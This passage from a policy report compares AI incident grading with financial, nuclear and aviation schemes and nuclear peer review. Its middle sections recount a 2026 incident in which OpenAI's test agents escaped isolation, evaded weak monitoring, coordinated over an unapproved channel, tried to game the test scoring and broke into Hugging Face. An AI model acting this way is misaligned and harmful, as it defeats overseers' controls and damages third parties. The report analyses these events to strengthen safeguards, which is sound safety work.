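DORA's thresholds lie between these extremes. They include effects on more than 10 per cent of a firm's users or 100,000 clients, disruption lasting more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and losses above €100,000. An AI law could use similar figures, and most developers could check an incident against them on the day they discover it.

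#### Harm that never stops

Some harm has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. No single date marks when this became an incident. If the rules count it as one, the duty to report it never ends, and if they don't, regulators never hear about it. The figure doesn't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many of them would have had these problems anyway.

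Gomez and colleagues suggest tolerance levels for this kind of harm. Banks expect to lose some money to fraud and investigate when losses exceed a set limit. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. AI developers could measure a harm continuously and report when it rises sharply, stays high for a set period or passes a fixed limit.

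Suppose a regulator required developers to file a report when more than 0.08 per cent of weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania. If a new model raised the rate from 0.07 to 0.10 per cent, the developer would have to report the increase, even though nobody could point to a particular conversation as the cause. If the number of users stayed the same, about 200,000 more people a week would be showing these signs.

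A limit on the rate alone would miss growth in the number of people affected. If ChatGPT's users doubled and the rate stayed at 0.07 per cent, that number would rise to a million without triggering a report, so regulators would need a second limit on the total. They would also have to decide whether the present rate is acceptable, because a baseline taken from current data treats it as normal.

Companies would need to measure the same thing before anyone could set common limits. OpenAI counts signs of mental health crises, while Anthropic has studied 1.5 million conversations for signs that its Claude models could leave people less able to think or act for themselves. Anthropic found severe potential for this in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The two measures overlap, but a regulator could not add them together or use them to compare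 the chatbots' safety. Gomez and colleagues therefore want agreed definitions first, then continuous monitoring, then tolerance levels. Without these steps, each developer will in effect choose its own tolerance levels.

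## Grading AI near misses by the safeguards that remained

Legal reporting thresholds mostly require harm, so they can miss cases where an AI system escapes its test environment but someone else's defences stop it before it does much damage. The safety layers approach in INES rates such events by counting the safeguards that remained to prevent the worst possible accident. Raters could do the same for AI today, although they would have to guess some of the inputs.

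### Hazards and safeguards at an AI company

For AI, the maximum potential consequences would depend on what a model can do and what it can reach. Developers measure what it can do by testing for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping to make a biological weapon. What it can reach depends on its tools, its permissions and the systems it connects to.

The IAEA sets this ceiling separately for each kind of work, so storing waste and reprocessing fuel can have different ceilings at the same plant. An AI developer would need to do the same, because a model that answers customers' questions without any tools is a much smaller hazard than thousands of copies of it running code on a research network. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests would not lower the ceiling, because the ceiling is set as if such safeguards had failed.

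Four kinds of safeguard could serve as safety layers:

| Safeguard | What it does | When it would count as a layer |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Keeps the model away from the internet and other systems | No shared service gives the model another way out |
| Monitoring | Detects dangerous behaviour | A person or an automatic system can stop the model in time, and reliably does |
| Human approval | Makes risky actions wait for a person's consent | The person understands the request and has time to refuse it |
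| The target's own defences | Detect and block an intruder | They do not rely on the developer noticing first |

The condition for monitoring mirrors the IAEA's rule on regular checks, so an AI monitor that only writes to a log would not add to the count. The IAEA similarly counts containment only if it would bring the worst possible accident down into a lower band of levels. A barrier that confined an escaped model to a few research computers might meet that condition, but a spending limit probably would not if the model could steal computing power.

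### The break-in at Hugging Face

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI ran in the summer of 2026 to measure how well its newest models could hack. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without several of the safeguards it uses with customers. The models worked as agents in separate, isolated environments. They had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software through a shared internal server.

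The trouble began in May, two months before the break-in, when agents in training started leaving one another notes on the shared server. Some used the server to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the incident did not grasp its significance. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's August technical report, staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July.

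By 8 July agents had found another way to the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, found login credentials that some of its users had exposed publicly, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents in separate environments had been using an unapproved channel that week. They worked out a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. OpenAI says the effort gained them nothing because its scoring system did not run the check they were trying to pass.

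Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by an autonomous system of unknown origin. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI's security tool raised another alert on 19 July, and a day later staff realised that OpenAI's own models had carried out the intrusion.

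The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, taken credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and data it hosts. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests.

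### Rating the harm

The ratings here and below are illustrative because no official scale exists for such an incident. INES raters consider actual consequences first, and the five-level anchors from the Delphi survey can be used to rate those here. Nobody was hurt, so physical harm is Level 1. Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and hired forensic specialists. This almost certainly cost more than $10,000, which would make the financial loss at least Level 2, or "Minor".

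OpenAI's own losses may have been much larger, because it shut down the research model and paused its largest planned training run. But INES doesn't count precautionary evacuations, and by the same reasoning an AI scale would leave out the cost of a precautionary pause. Otherwise, a company would get a worse rating for responding well.

The Delphi anchors have no equivalent of the INES criteria for damage inside a nuclear plant, and grading this incident requires one. Agents took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This resembles a large radioactive spill that stays within the plant building.

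### Counting the layers

OpenAI's isolation failed. Agents broke out of their separate environments, met a network block, and got round that through the shared server.

Monitoring was weak. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. Its general security tools raised alerts before the break-in, but testing continued.

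The agents had no human approval, and one agent's go-ahead to another was a poor substitute. The first agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission.

Some agents refused to take part, but a rater who counts such refusals as a safeguard could overestimate the protection they gave. Among 1,200 agents, even a 99 per cent refusal rate would leave 12 willing to go ahead, and one of them may be enough to cause harm.

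That leaves Hugging Face's defences, which detected and stopped the agents after they got in. A strict rater would count only this layer, but a more generous one would add OpenAI's security monitoring, because the alert of 19 July led staff to shut the tests down. INES allows credit for the time available to respond, and if the worst accident would have taken weeks to develop, the alert came early enough to prevent it.

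Raters could also disagree about the worst possible accident. Many organisations download models and data from Hugging Face, so an intruder who altered them might have spread the damage very widely. The first column of ratings below is for raters who think these models could have caused a disaster on that scale, and the second is for those who think the worst outcome was a large theft of private data.

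| Layers counted | Worst accident at Level 5 to 7 | Worst accident at Level 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One: Hugging Face's defences | 3 | 2 |
| Two: Hugging Face's defences and OpenAI's security monitoring | 2 | 1 |

The July escape repeated one that staff had supposedly dealt with days earlier. A repeat would normally justify adding a level, but the limits on such additions leave all four ratings unchanged.

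The strict count is more convincing because OpenAI's security monitoring was too unreliable to count as a layer. It had already failed to produce a lasting stop after the June alert and the July crash, and the alert that worked came six days after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios also reports that the agents could reach credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, so the monitoring was not fully independent of the system it watched. The column is harder to choose because it depends on what these models could have done with more time.

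Even so, the method would have been useful before anyone outside OpenAI noticed a problem. When the server crashed on 4 July, the agents had done little harm, so a scale based on harm would have given the event its lowest rating. A rater who listed the remaining safeguards would have found that the agents had already got past the isolation and that nobody had stopped them after the first alert. Only the defences of outside organisations remained, so the rater would have assigned Level 2 or 3. A rule that halted testing after any event at Level 2 or above, until somebody had fully explained it, might well have prevented the break-in.

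A rating based on the number of remaining safeguards also depends less on who is responsible. Schneier, a security expert, thinks the same break-in by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. The rating would have been the same, because the same safeguards would have remained.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a developer relies on isolation and monitoring, and each fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 times.

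Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model to estimate how much a shared cause changes this. They assume that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures comes from a shared cause that disables both at once, while the rest are independent. If each safeguard fails with probability p, then:

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers two separate failures that coincide. With p at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about once in 900 times. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, a double failure is about eleven times as likely as it would be if none did.

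The table extends the calculation to three safeguards, assuming that the shared cause disables all of them.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 900 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 200 |

When β is 0.1, a third safeguard barely helps, so a developer would do better to remove the shared cause than to add another monitor of the same kind.

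Shared causes are a particular worry when one AI model monitors another. Models from the same family may share blind spots and accept the same bad arguments. The METR inquiry gives some evidence of this. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators had far too much data to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have caught it. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the agents' reasoning.

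These models analysed records after the event, not monitoring agents live, and the inquiry did not compare them with unrelated models. Credulity may be a general weakness of current models. If so, buying a monitor from another company would not remove the shared cause, though it would probably still reduce β.

Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models for its investigation, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, another developer's open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers. The safeguards on one company's product thus hindered another company's defence, and a simple count of layers would miss this kind of dependence.

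AI agents also differ from anything in the IAEA's examples because they look for weaknesses and can tell each other about them. Once one agent had found a way out, it could post instructions for the others, so a safeguard that had held 99 times might fail almost every time afterwards. This makes the agents more like intruders than faulty equipment, and INES was not designed to rate the actions of intruders.

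OpenAI drew a similar conclusion in its technical report, which calls for several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective. OpenAI now isolates risky work both inside each environment and separately at the cluster level. A rater could count these as two layers if no shared server provides a way to bypass both.

### The aviation method

European aviation authorities also have to grade many events that hurt nobody. They use the European Risk Classification Scheme, set out in Regulation (EU) 2020/2034. An assessor first identifies the worst accident likely to have followed if the event had escalated, and rates it by its type and how many people it could have killed. The assessor then goes through a fixed list of barriers, including equipment design, operating procedures, warning systems and last-moment recovery, and judges which failed and which remained. A matrix combines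 the two results into a risk score.

Suppose two airliners come too close together. The worst likely accident is a collision that could kill hundreds of people. If a controller notices early, the cockpit alarms and the crew's own lookout are still in reserve, so the event scores lower than if one crew swerves at the last moment after everything else has failed.

The scheme differs from INES in two ways that would help with AI. First, it uses the worst likely accident, where INES uses the worst physically possible one. A sufficiently capable model with internet access could in principle do almost anything, so the INES rule would put most escapes by advanced models in the top column, and raters would learn very little from it. For the Hugging Face incident, an aviation-style assessor would have to consider what the agents were likely to do next. They were seeking answers to a test, so a wider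 theft of data was more likely than an attack on a power grid.

That approach relies heavily on the agents' goals, which is itself a risk. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access that might be useful to the group, so their goals on 13 July differed somewhat from the ones they had started with.

Aviation also gives the barriers different weights, while INES mostly counts each layer as one. An escape that a well-tested isolation system stopped and an escape that an outsider happened to notice might both leave one layer, but the second is more alarming, and weighting would reflect that. However, aviation can use the records of millions of flights a year to judge how effective each barrier is, whereas the weights in an AI scheme would at first be little more than opinions.

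### The top of the scale

Ratings for near misses stop at Level 3, so an AI scale would also need criteria for its upper levels. One possible source is the work of Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides loss of control into three degrees by severity and persistence. A "deviation" causes limited harm that people can correct. "Bounded" loss of control is far more severe, but people can still contain it. "Strict" loss of control is severe and permanent.

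A scale might put the worst deviations at Level 4, bounded loss of control at Levels 5 and 6, and strict loss of control at Level 7. This would clearly define the top of the scale without waiting for an AI accident the size of Chernobyl. These levels would cover only systems that act against their operators' wishes, so the scale would still need ordinary measures of harm for cases where a person uses AI to attack someone.

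The Hugging Face incident was a deviation in terms of degree of loss of control, since OpenAI shut the model down and locked away its weights within weeks. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The two judgements are compatible, because the degree of loss of control describes how far the event went, while Cotra was judging how close it came to something worse. Her feeling is hard to check, but counting the safeguards that remained would at least show where two experts disagreed.

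Persistence is also hard to judge early. On 16 July nobody knew whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, let alone whether anyone could switch them off, so a first rating would again have to be a minimum.

### What raters would need to know

Nuclear raters can look up three things that AI raters would have to estimate. The first is an inventory of the hazard. A plant's operator knows roughly how much radioactive material is on the site, whereas an AI developer has only test results. The break-in happened while OpenAI was running such tests. Tests of a single copy of a model can also understate the danger from a thousand cooperating copies. The agents in the break-in pooled their discoveries and achieved more together than OpenAI thinks any of them could have done alone.

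Raters also need authorised operating limits, which at a nuclear plant separate a permitted reduction in safeguards from a breach. OpenAI deliberately switched off safeguards for its test, and there were no comparable limits for judging whether this was acceptable.

OpenAI has since adopted its own rules, which require it to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and testing that uses tools. When one of the most severe alerts arrives, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false. These rules bring monitoring close to being a real safety layer, but OpenAI can change them whenever it likes, whereas a nuclear operator can't change the terms of its own licence.

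Finally, raters need measured failure rates. OpenAI reports that with the instructions and software its customers use, the models' tendency to break into other systems during the test can fall more than a hundredfold. A safeguard that lets through fewer than one attempt in 100 would meet the IAEA's rule of thumb. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both findings are encouraging, but OpenAI measured them after the event, when it knew what to look for. It had also tuned its monitors to spot this kind of behaviour, so they would probably do better on this incident than on the next.

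Testing a safeguard properly takes many trials. If it works 300 times in a row, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails no more than once in 100 times. Showing directly, with the same confidence, that a combination of safeguards fails no more than once in 10,000 times would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the hardest real conditions, because a safeguard tested only on easy tasks might never face an agent with a reason to get round it. In July, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from the 198 that no model had solved.

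Better incident reports would supply some of this information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse. METR had documented 44 incidents at the leading developers by May 2026, and Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed break-ins by their own models during testing. If the reports on these cases listed which safeguards were running, which failed and what stopped the agents, raters could count the layers of safeguards in each case and begin to learn which safeguards tend to fail together.

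## How a nuclear peer review works

Counting the safeguards around a hazard requires knowing which ones work, and the people who rely on a safeguard every day may be the last to notice that it has weakened. Nuclear operators therefore let experts from other plants observe them. Every WANO member must host a review of each of its plants about every four years, with a follow-up two years later, according to WANO's *Peer Review*. In the United States, INPO runs one of WANO's regional centres, organises that centre's reviews, and makes its own visit to each plant midway between reviews.

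### Preparing for a review

Reviewers compare the plant with a written standard called the Performance Objectives and Criteria. Each objective broadly describes good performance in one area of work, and its criteria fill in the details. INPO describes the current version in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. The standard covers 15 areas, and INPO and WANO issue it jointly so that reviewers everywhere use the same one. The industry helps write it, but INPO makes no allowance for an individual utility's circumstances, such as a labour agreement that makes an objective harder to meet.

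Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, took part in a review in 2013 and described the process in Nuclear Engineering International. He thought the standard read like a description of an ideal nuclear station. Plants can study it as much as they like beforehand. Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, calls it an "open book quiz" in a set of slides titled *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*. But even good plants struggle to meet the objectives consistently.

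A WANO team usually has about 18 to 25 people. The leader must have been a plant manager or held a similar position, with at least ten years in the industry. The others need at least five years in the industry and experience as a supervisor or above. WANO tries to include someone from each of its regions. It recruits reviewers from its member companies, so most of them work for other operators and will have their own plant reviewed before long.

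INPO has a larger permanent staff, but about a third of its technical employees are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. It also expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. An American team may include someone from the company under review, who can explain how the plant does things and share the lessons with colleagues afterward.

About six months before the review, the plant sends the team its organisation charts, procedures, performance data, analyses of past events and a self-assessment. The team leader also visits in advance. WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), a guide to reviews of new plants before they start up, allows two to four days for this visit, during which the leader explains the method to the plant's staff. Reviewers then study the documents and phone the people they will work with, so they arrive with a list of suspected weaknesses.

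### At the plant

The team spends at least ten long working days on site. After a tour in small groups, the reviewers split up by subject to watch people work, interview staff and check records. They base their conclusions mainly on what they see. To learn how people would handle an accident, they also watch control room crews deal with simulated emergencies.

Each reviewer has a counterpart, a plant employee who works in the same field. The counterpart answers questions, checks the reviewer's notes for mistakes, and says whether something the reviewer saw was typical. The whole team meets every day to compare notes.

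Suppose a reviewer sees a technician working from an out-of-date procedure. The counterpart agrees that it happened but thinks it was unusual. That evening, another reviewer reports that operators in the simulator also had an old procedure, and a third has found several in the maintenance workshop. The technician's slip now looks like part of a problem with how the plant updates its documents, which none of the reviewers could have established alone.

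If the problem is serious enough, the team writes an "area for improvement", which covers the gap, its causes, the facts that support the finding, how widespread the problem is, and what harm it has done or could do. The team also tries to explain why managers had not already found and fixed the problem. Reviewers record strengths too, so that other plants can copy them.

The reviewers discuss each draft with their counterparts at the plant, and senior managers can challenge the facts at a final briefing. This could tempt a team to soften its findings to avoid conflict, but it also makes the findings harder to dismiss later, because the plant has already agreed to the facts.

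The team then presents the main findings to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), teams often add subjective comments at this meeting about problems they suspect but cannot yet demonstrate. The chief executive can act on these suspicions even though they would be out of place in a formal report.

### Following up

After a WANO review, staff at the regional centre who were not on the review team check the findings for consistency. The plant plans corrective actions, and WANO can send experts to help. About two years later, a smaller team, often including some of the original reviewers, visits the plant to see whether the actions worked.

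INPO replaced its own full evaluations with "continuum site visits" as part of a 2021 overhaul. The basic team has four members, and INPO sends more people if a plant's performance warrants it. This arrangement spares good plants a lot of work, but it relies on INPO noticing trouble between visits.

INPO collects data from every plant all year. One staff member watches about six plants for early signs of decline and sends their managers a summary twice a quarter. INPO gives more attention to plants that appear weaker. Place told Gallier that just under 70 per cent of plants are in the category that needs the least attention, and that INPO wants to reach 90 per cent by 2030. WANO's *Overview of services* describes a similar system that WANO is introducing for its members worldwide.

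### Leadership, training and safety culture

Much of a review covers how people run the plant. Reviewers look at whether managers set high standards, whether training fixes the weaknesses it is meant to fix, and whether staff plan work properly. INPO also reviews each utility's head office every six years, because executives there decide on budgets, staffing and major repairs.

Reviewers pay particular attention to corrective action, the process by which a plant records a problem, finds its cause, fixes it and checks that the fix worked. A plant that records many small problems may be in better shape than one that records few, because its staff are looking for them. Reviewers therefore need to examine how the plant handled its problems rather than how many it recorded.

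INPO also evaluates each plant's training programmes, but a separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit them. Five board members hear each case, and at most two of them can come from utilities. In 2006 the board renewed accreditation for 148 of the 160 programmes it considered and put the other 12, at two plants, on probation. Both plants improved those programmes and later had their accreditation renewed.

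Safety culture is the hardest thing to review. In 2012, INPO published a list of the traits of a healthy safety culture, which it developed with WANO and the NRC. Reviewers look for signs of these traits throughout the visit, such as whether a worker stops a job when something seems wrong and how the supervisor reacts. They have no separate test for the traits. The team leader discusses the culture with the chief executive at the exit meeting.

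This is sensible, but it is not a measurement, because people tend to behave better when they are being watched and two reviewers may read the same behaviour differently. Questionnaires avoid some of these problems but have others. In *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory tried a safety culture scale at one plant, and it failed to distinguish between groups of staff whom they expected to differ.

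A larger study, *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014), gave more encouraging results. It compared safety culture surveys at American plants with other measures of the plants' safety. Plants with better survey results tended to perform better at the time, but the surveys predicted later performance less well. That is a drawback because the main reason to assess culture is to catch a decline before it causes an accident.

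The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is a warning about relying on any of these methods. In 2002 workers there discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had taken years, and INPO was evaluating plants about every two years, so its teams had very probably visited while the lid was corroding. INPO concluded that weaknesses in safety culture had contributed. It told every American plant to study the case with managers, assess its own safety culture regularly and investigate any condition that staff could not readily explain. In 2005 INPO added principles of safety culture to its review standard.

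### A grade for the whole plant

INPO also gives each plant an overall grade from 1 to 5. The grading grew out of a 1983 workshop for chief executives, where INPO presented an assessment of each plant's performance along with other indicators. The executives wanted to know more precisely how their plants compared with the standard.

A grade of 1 means excellent, and a 5 means that the plant's safety margin is substantially reduced. As of 2007, INPO had not given a 5 for more than a decade. The grade is largely a judgement about management. Plants graded 1 or 2 typically have strong leaders, reliable equipment and staff who criticise their own work. At plants graded 3 or 4, managers may set low standards, equipment problems may be widespread, and workers may lack basic knowledge.

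The grades are also relative to a rising standard. INPO said in 2007 that the number of plants graded 1 or 2 had stayed fairly constant even though performance had improved greatly. WANO, which added its own confidential grade after Fukushima, rates each plant relative to the rest of the industry worldwide, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). Such grades can be used to identify the weakest plants but not to tell whether the industry as a whole is becoming safer.

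INPO tells the chief executive the grade privately at the exit meeting. INPO's board sets the policy on who else receives the report, which the industry's mutual insurer can see but the public cannot.

The grades are secret from outsiders, but chief executives, who are best placed to act on them, have learned one another's. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the executives the latest grades for every utility, by name. An executive with a poor grade had to sit among people whose own businesses would be damaged by an accident at that plant. Ellis also lists the executives' annual conference and peer pressure among the reasons that INPO works.

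### Learning from other plants' mistakes

A review team visits only every couple of years, so plants need a way to warn one another between visits. American plants must report events and equipment failures to INPO through a shared database. The first report is due within six business days for the most urgent cases and within 30 days for others. A complete report on a routine event can take up to 90 days.

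In 2007 American plants were filing more than 2,000 of these reports a year, about 30 to 40 per plant. Many plants use similar equipment, so one plant's discovery can help dozens of others. For example, staff at one plant found scoring on a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, which could have stopped the generator from working. Other plants then inspected their own generators before any of them failed.

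INPO's analysts look for events that could happen elsewhere and send out reports at four levels:

| INPO event report | What it contains | What plants must do |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Recommendations on a significant event, a critical issue or a harmful trend | Carry them out |
| Level 2 | Recommendations on a wider concern that affects safety or reliability | Carry them out |
| Level 3 | News of an important event and its lessons | Review it and act if appropriate |
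| Level 4 | Analysis of a notable trend | Review it and act if appropriate |

These levels run in the opposite direction to those of INES, with Level 1 the most important. Unlike INES levels, they grade how strongly other plants need to respond. A minor fault in a very common part could be rated Level 0 on INES and still justify a Level 1 report from INPO. An AI industry that wanted both kinds of information would probably need two scales.

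Review teams check whether plants have acted on the recommendations, which makes warnings less likely to be overlooked. During one evaluation, reviewers following up an earlier report found a transformer that would probably have failed catastrophically, and the plant dealt with it in time.

WANO also shares reports among its members in different countries, and when an event is likely to make the news, it sends chief executives a short account of what happened. However, INPO says in its chapter of the NRC report that increasingly complex American export controls have in recent years reduced what it shares with WANO.

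### The IAEA's missions

The IAEA runs a more public form of peer review. Its Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) programme began in 1982, before WANO existed. A mission starts with a request from a government, according to the IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022). The methods are much the same as WANO's. Reviewers receive a package of documents in advance, conduct interviews, observe work, hold daily meetings and work with counterparts at the plant.

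| | WANO peer review | OSART mission |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the visit | Duty of membership | Request from a government |
| Standard | Performance Objectives and Criteria | IAEA safety standards |
| Team | About 18 to 25 people | Up to 16 experts, none from the host country |
| Overall grade | Yes, but confidential | None |
| Follow-up | After about 2 years | After 12 to 18 months |
| Who sees the report | The operator and WANO | The operator, the regulator, the government and often the public |

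IAEA's *How to OSART* (2023) explains that the plant can hold a press conference on the last day. The team's detailed notes stay restricted, but the IAEA writes an official report with all the recommendations, which the operator and regulator can comment on before it is final. Once the IAEA lifts the restrictions on a report, its findings go into a database that people in the industry can request. Some governments also publish the reports. The British government's website has the full IAEA report on the Sizewell B plant.

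At the follow-up visit, about four people judge whether the plant has resolved each issue, made satisfactory progress on it, or made too little progress. An outsider who has the final report can therefore see what the reviewers found and whether the plant fixed it. The IAEA had carried out 156 follow-up visits by May 2022, according to an IAEA brochure.

OSART's weakness is that it reviews a plant only if the government requests a review. A government with a badly run plant may prefer not to request one, and publication gives it another reason not to. WANO's reviews cover nearly every plant in the world, partly because operators know the results will stay private.

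### Whether the results should stay private

The argument for confidentiality is that reviewers depend on what ordinary workers tell them. Kovynev writes that WANO might get less and worse information if its dealings with plant staff became public. A technician who admits to skipping a check helps the reviewers, but if a newspaper printed the admission, it could end the technician's career or help someone sue the company. INPO makes the same argument and expects its members to keep its documents out of lawsuits.

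The worry about disclosure has some basis. The NRC released several early INPO evaluations, including those of Browns Ferry in 1982 and Hatch in 1983, after a freedom of information request (NRC, 2020). By 2007 INPO was encouraging plants to let NRC staff read INPO evaluations at the plant or the utility's offices, presumably to keep copies out of government files.

It is harder to show that publicity would make people less candid. INPO and WANO both say it would, but both benefit from secrecy. The best evidence is the thousands of reports that plants share each year, including ones that make them look careless. These show that operators will be frank within a closed group, but not that they would stop being frank if outsiders saw some of the results.

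They might accept some publicity, since plants continue to host OSART missions whose reports may be published. This is an imperfect test, though, because OSART restricts access to its rawest material and gives no overall grade, and the plants most afraid of publicity may never take part.

The argument against confidentiality is that the public has to take INPO's word for its results. INPO says, for example, that the number of plants with low grades has fallen substantially, but outsiders cannot tell whether those plants improved or INPO became more lenient. They also cannot find out whether a local plant has had a poor grade for years, or whether INPO had warned a plant's managers about a weakness before an accident.

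The case for secrecy is strongest for interview notes and workers' names, which the public hardly needs. It is weaker for the final findings and whether the plant has dealt with them, which OSART sometimes publishes without obvious harm. Whether to publish grades is harder to decide, because it would put pressure on bad plants but also give every plant a reason to fight for a better grade, much as operators have argued over INES Levels 0 and 1. Publishing grades after several years might reduce that problem while still letting outsiders check how well INPO had spotted trouble.

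Secrecy is less risky in American nuclear power than in most industries because the NRC inspects the same plants and publishes its reports. INPO must also make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that INPO finds and the utility has not already reported.

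## What makes peer review work, and how it fared in other industries

Utilities' dues fund most of INPO's annual budget of about $110 million. INPO cannot fine or close a plant, and it keeps its grades from the public, but utilities still act on its findings for several reasons. An accident at one plant could cost every other owner money, the utilities' insurer reads INPO's reports, chief executives have to answer to one another, and the NRC can shut a plant whose managers ignore its problems.

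### Shared liability and a shared insurer

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor owners help pay for one another's accidents. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site carries $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor.

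If an accident did $5 billion of damage, the site's own insurance would pay the first $500 million. The other $4.5 billion would be split across 95 reactors, at about $47 million each, so a company with ten reactors would owe about $470 million for an accident at another company's plant. The owners' combined contribution is capped at about $15 billion.

This gives every owner a financial reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. But the Act also caps what owners can lose through their own carelessness, which somewhat weakens their reason to be careful at their own plants. Congress set the cap to encourage private investment.

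Jack Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation, calls the utilities' shared liability a "suicide pact" and says they founded INPO because Three Mile Island made them notice it. This is doubtful because the sums were small at the time. In 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor, and Congress did not raise the limit to $63 million until 1988. Three Mile Island cost the insurance pools about $71 million, well within the $140 million of private cover then available, so the other owners paid nothing under the Act. The utilities probably had more to fear from angry customers and stricter rules. Shared liability is a much stronger reason to support INPO now than it was then.

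Owners also need insurance for the cost of cleaning up their own sites. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of this coverage per site. Only one company sells it, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers. INPO's members have authorised it to give NEIL their evaluation reports, and INPO says the evaluation results affect members' premiums.

*Errata- Nuclear insurance Protection* (Clark, 2015), sent to the NRC, includes NEIL's 2014 policy for the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors. If INPO gives the plant a grade of 5, its lowest, the owner must tell NEIL within seven days and pay an extra premium. NEIL can also suspend cover for equipment it considers dangerous until the owner deals with the danger. If an accident anywhere drains NEIL's funds, NEIL can charge each member up to ten times that member's annual premium. South Texas paid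 about $4.8 million a year, so it could have owed up to another $48 million. Captive International (2019) reported that NEIL had never used this power.

Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Although Devanney gives no source, the policy does assume that INPO grades the plant. The extra premium is probably a fairly weak threat, because INPO rarely gives a 5 and insurance is a small part of a plant's costs. Losing insurance would be far more serious, because the owner would then be breaking the NRC's rules.

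Insurance can make accidents more likely because people take less care when somebody else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers reduce harm overall only if their monitoring and pricing more than offset this effect. NEIL has an advantage over most insurers here because INPO's experts already inspect every customer.

### Pressure from other chief executives

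Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* that Three Mile Island turned separate utilities into an industry with a common fate. INPO then gave the industry shared standards and a way to embarrass members who fell short. The law didn't require utilities to join, but they had little practical choice. Ellis credits one strong leader, William Lee of Duke Power, and describes the choice utilities faced at INPO's founding as an ultimatum.

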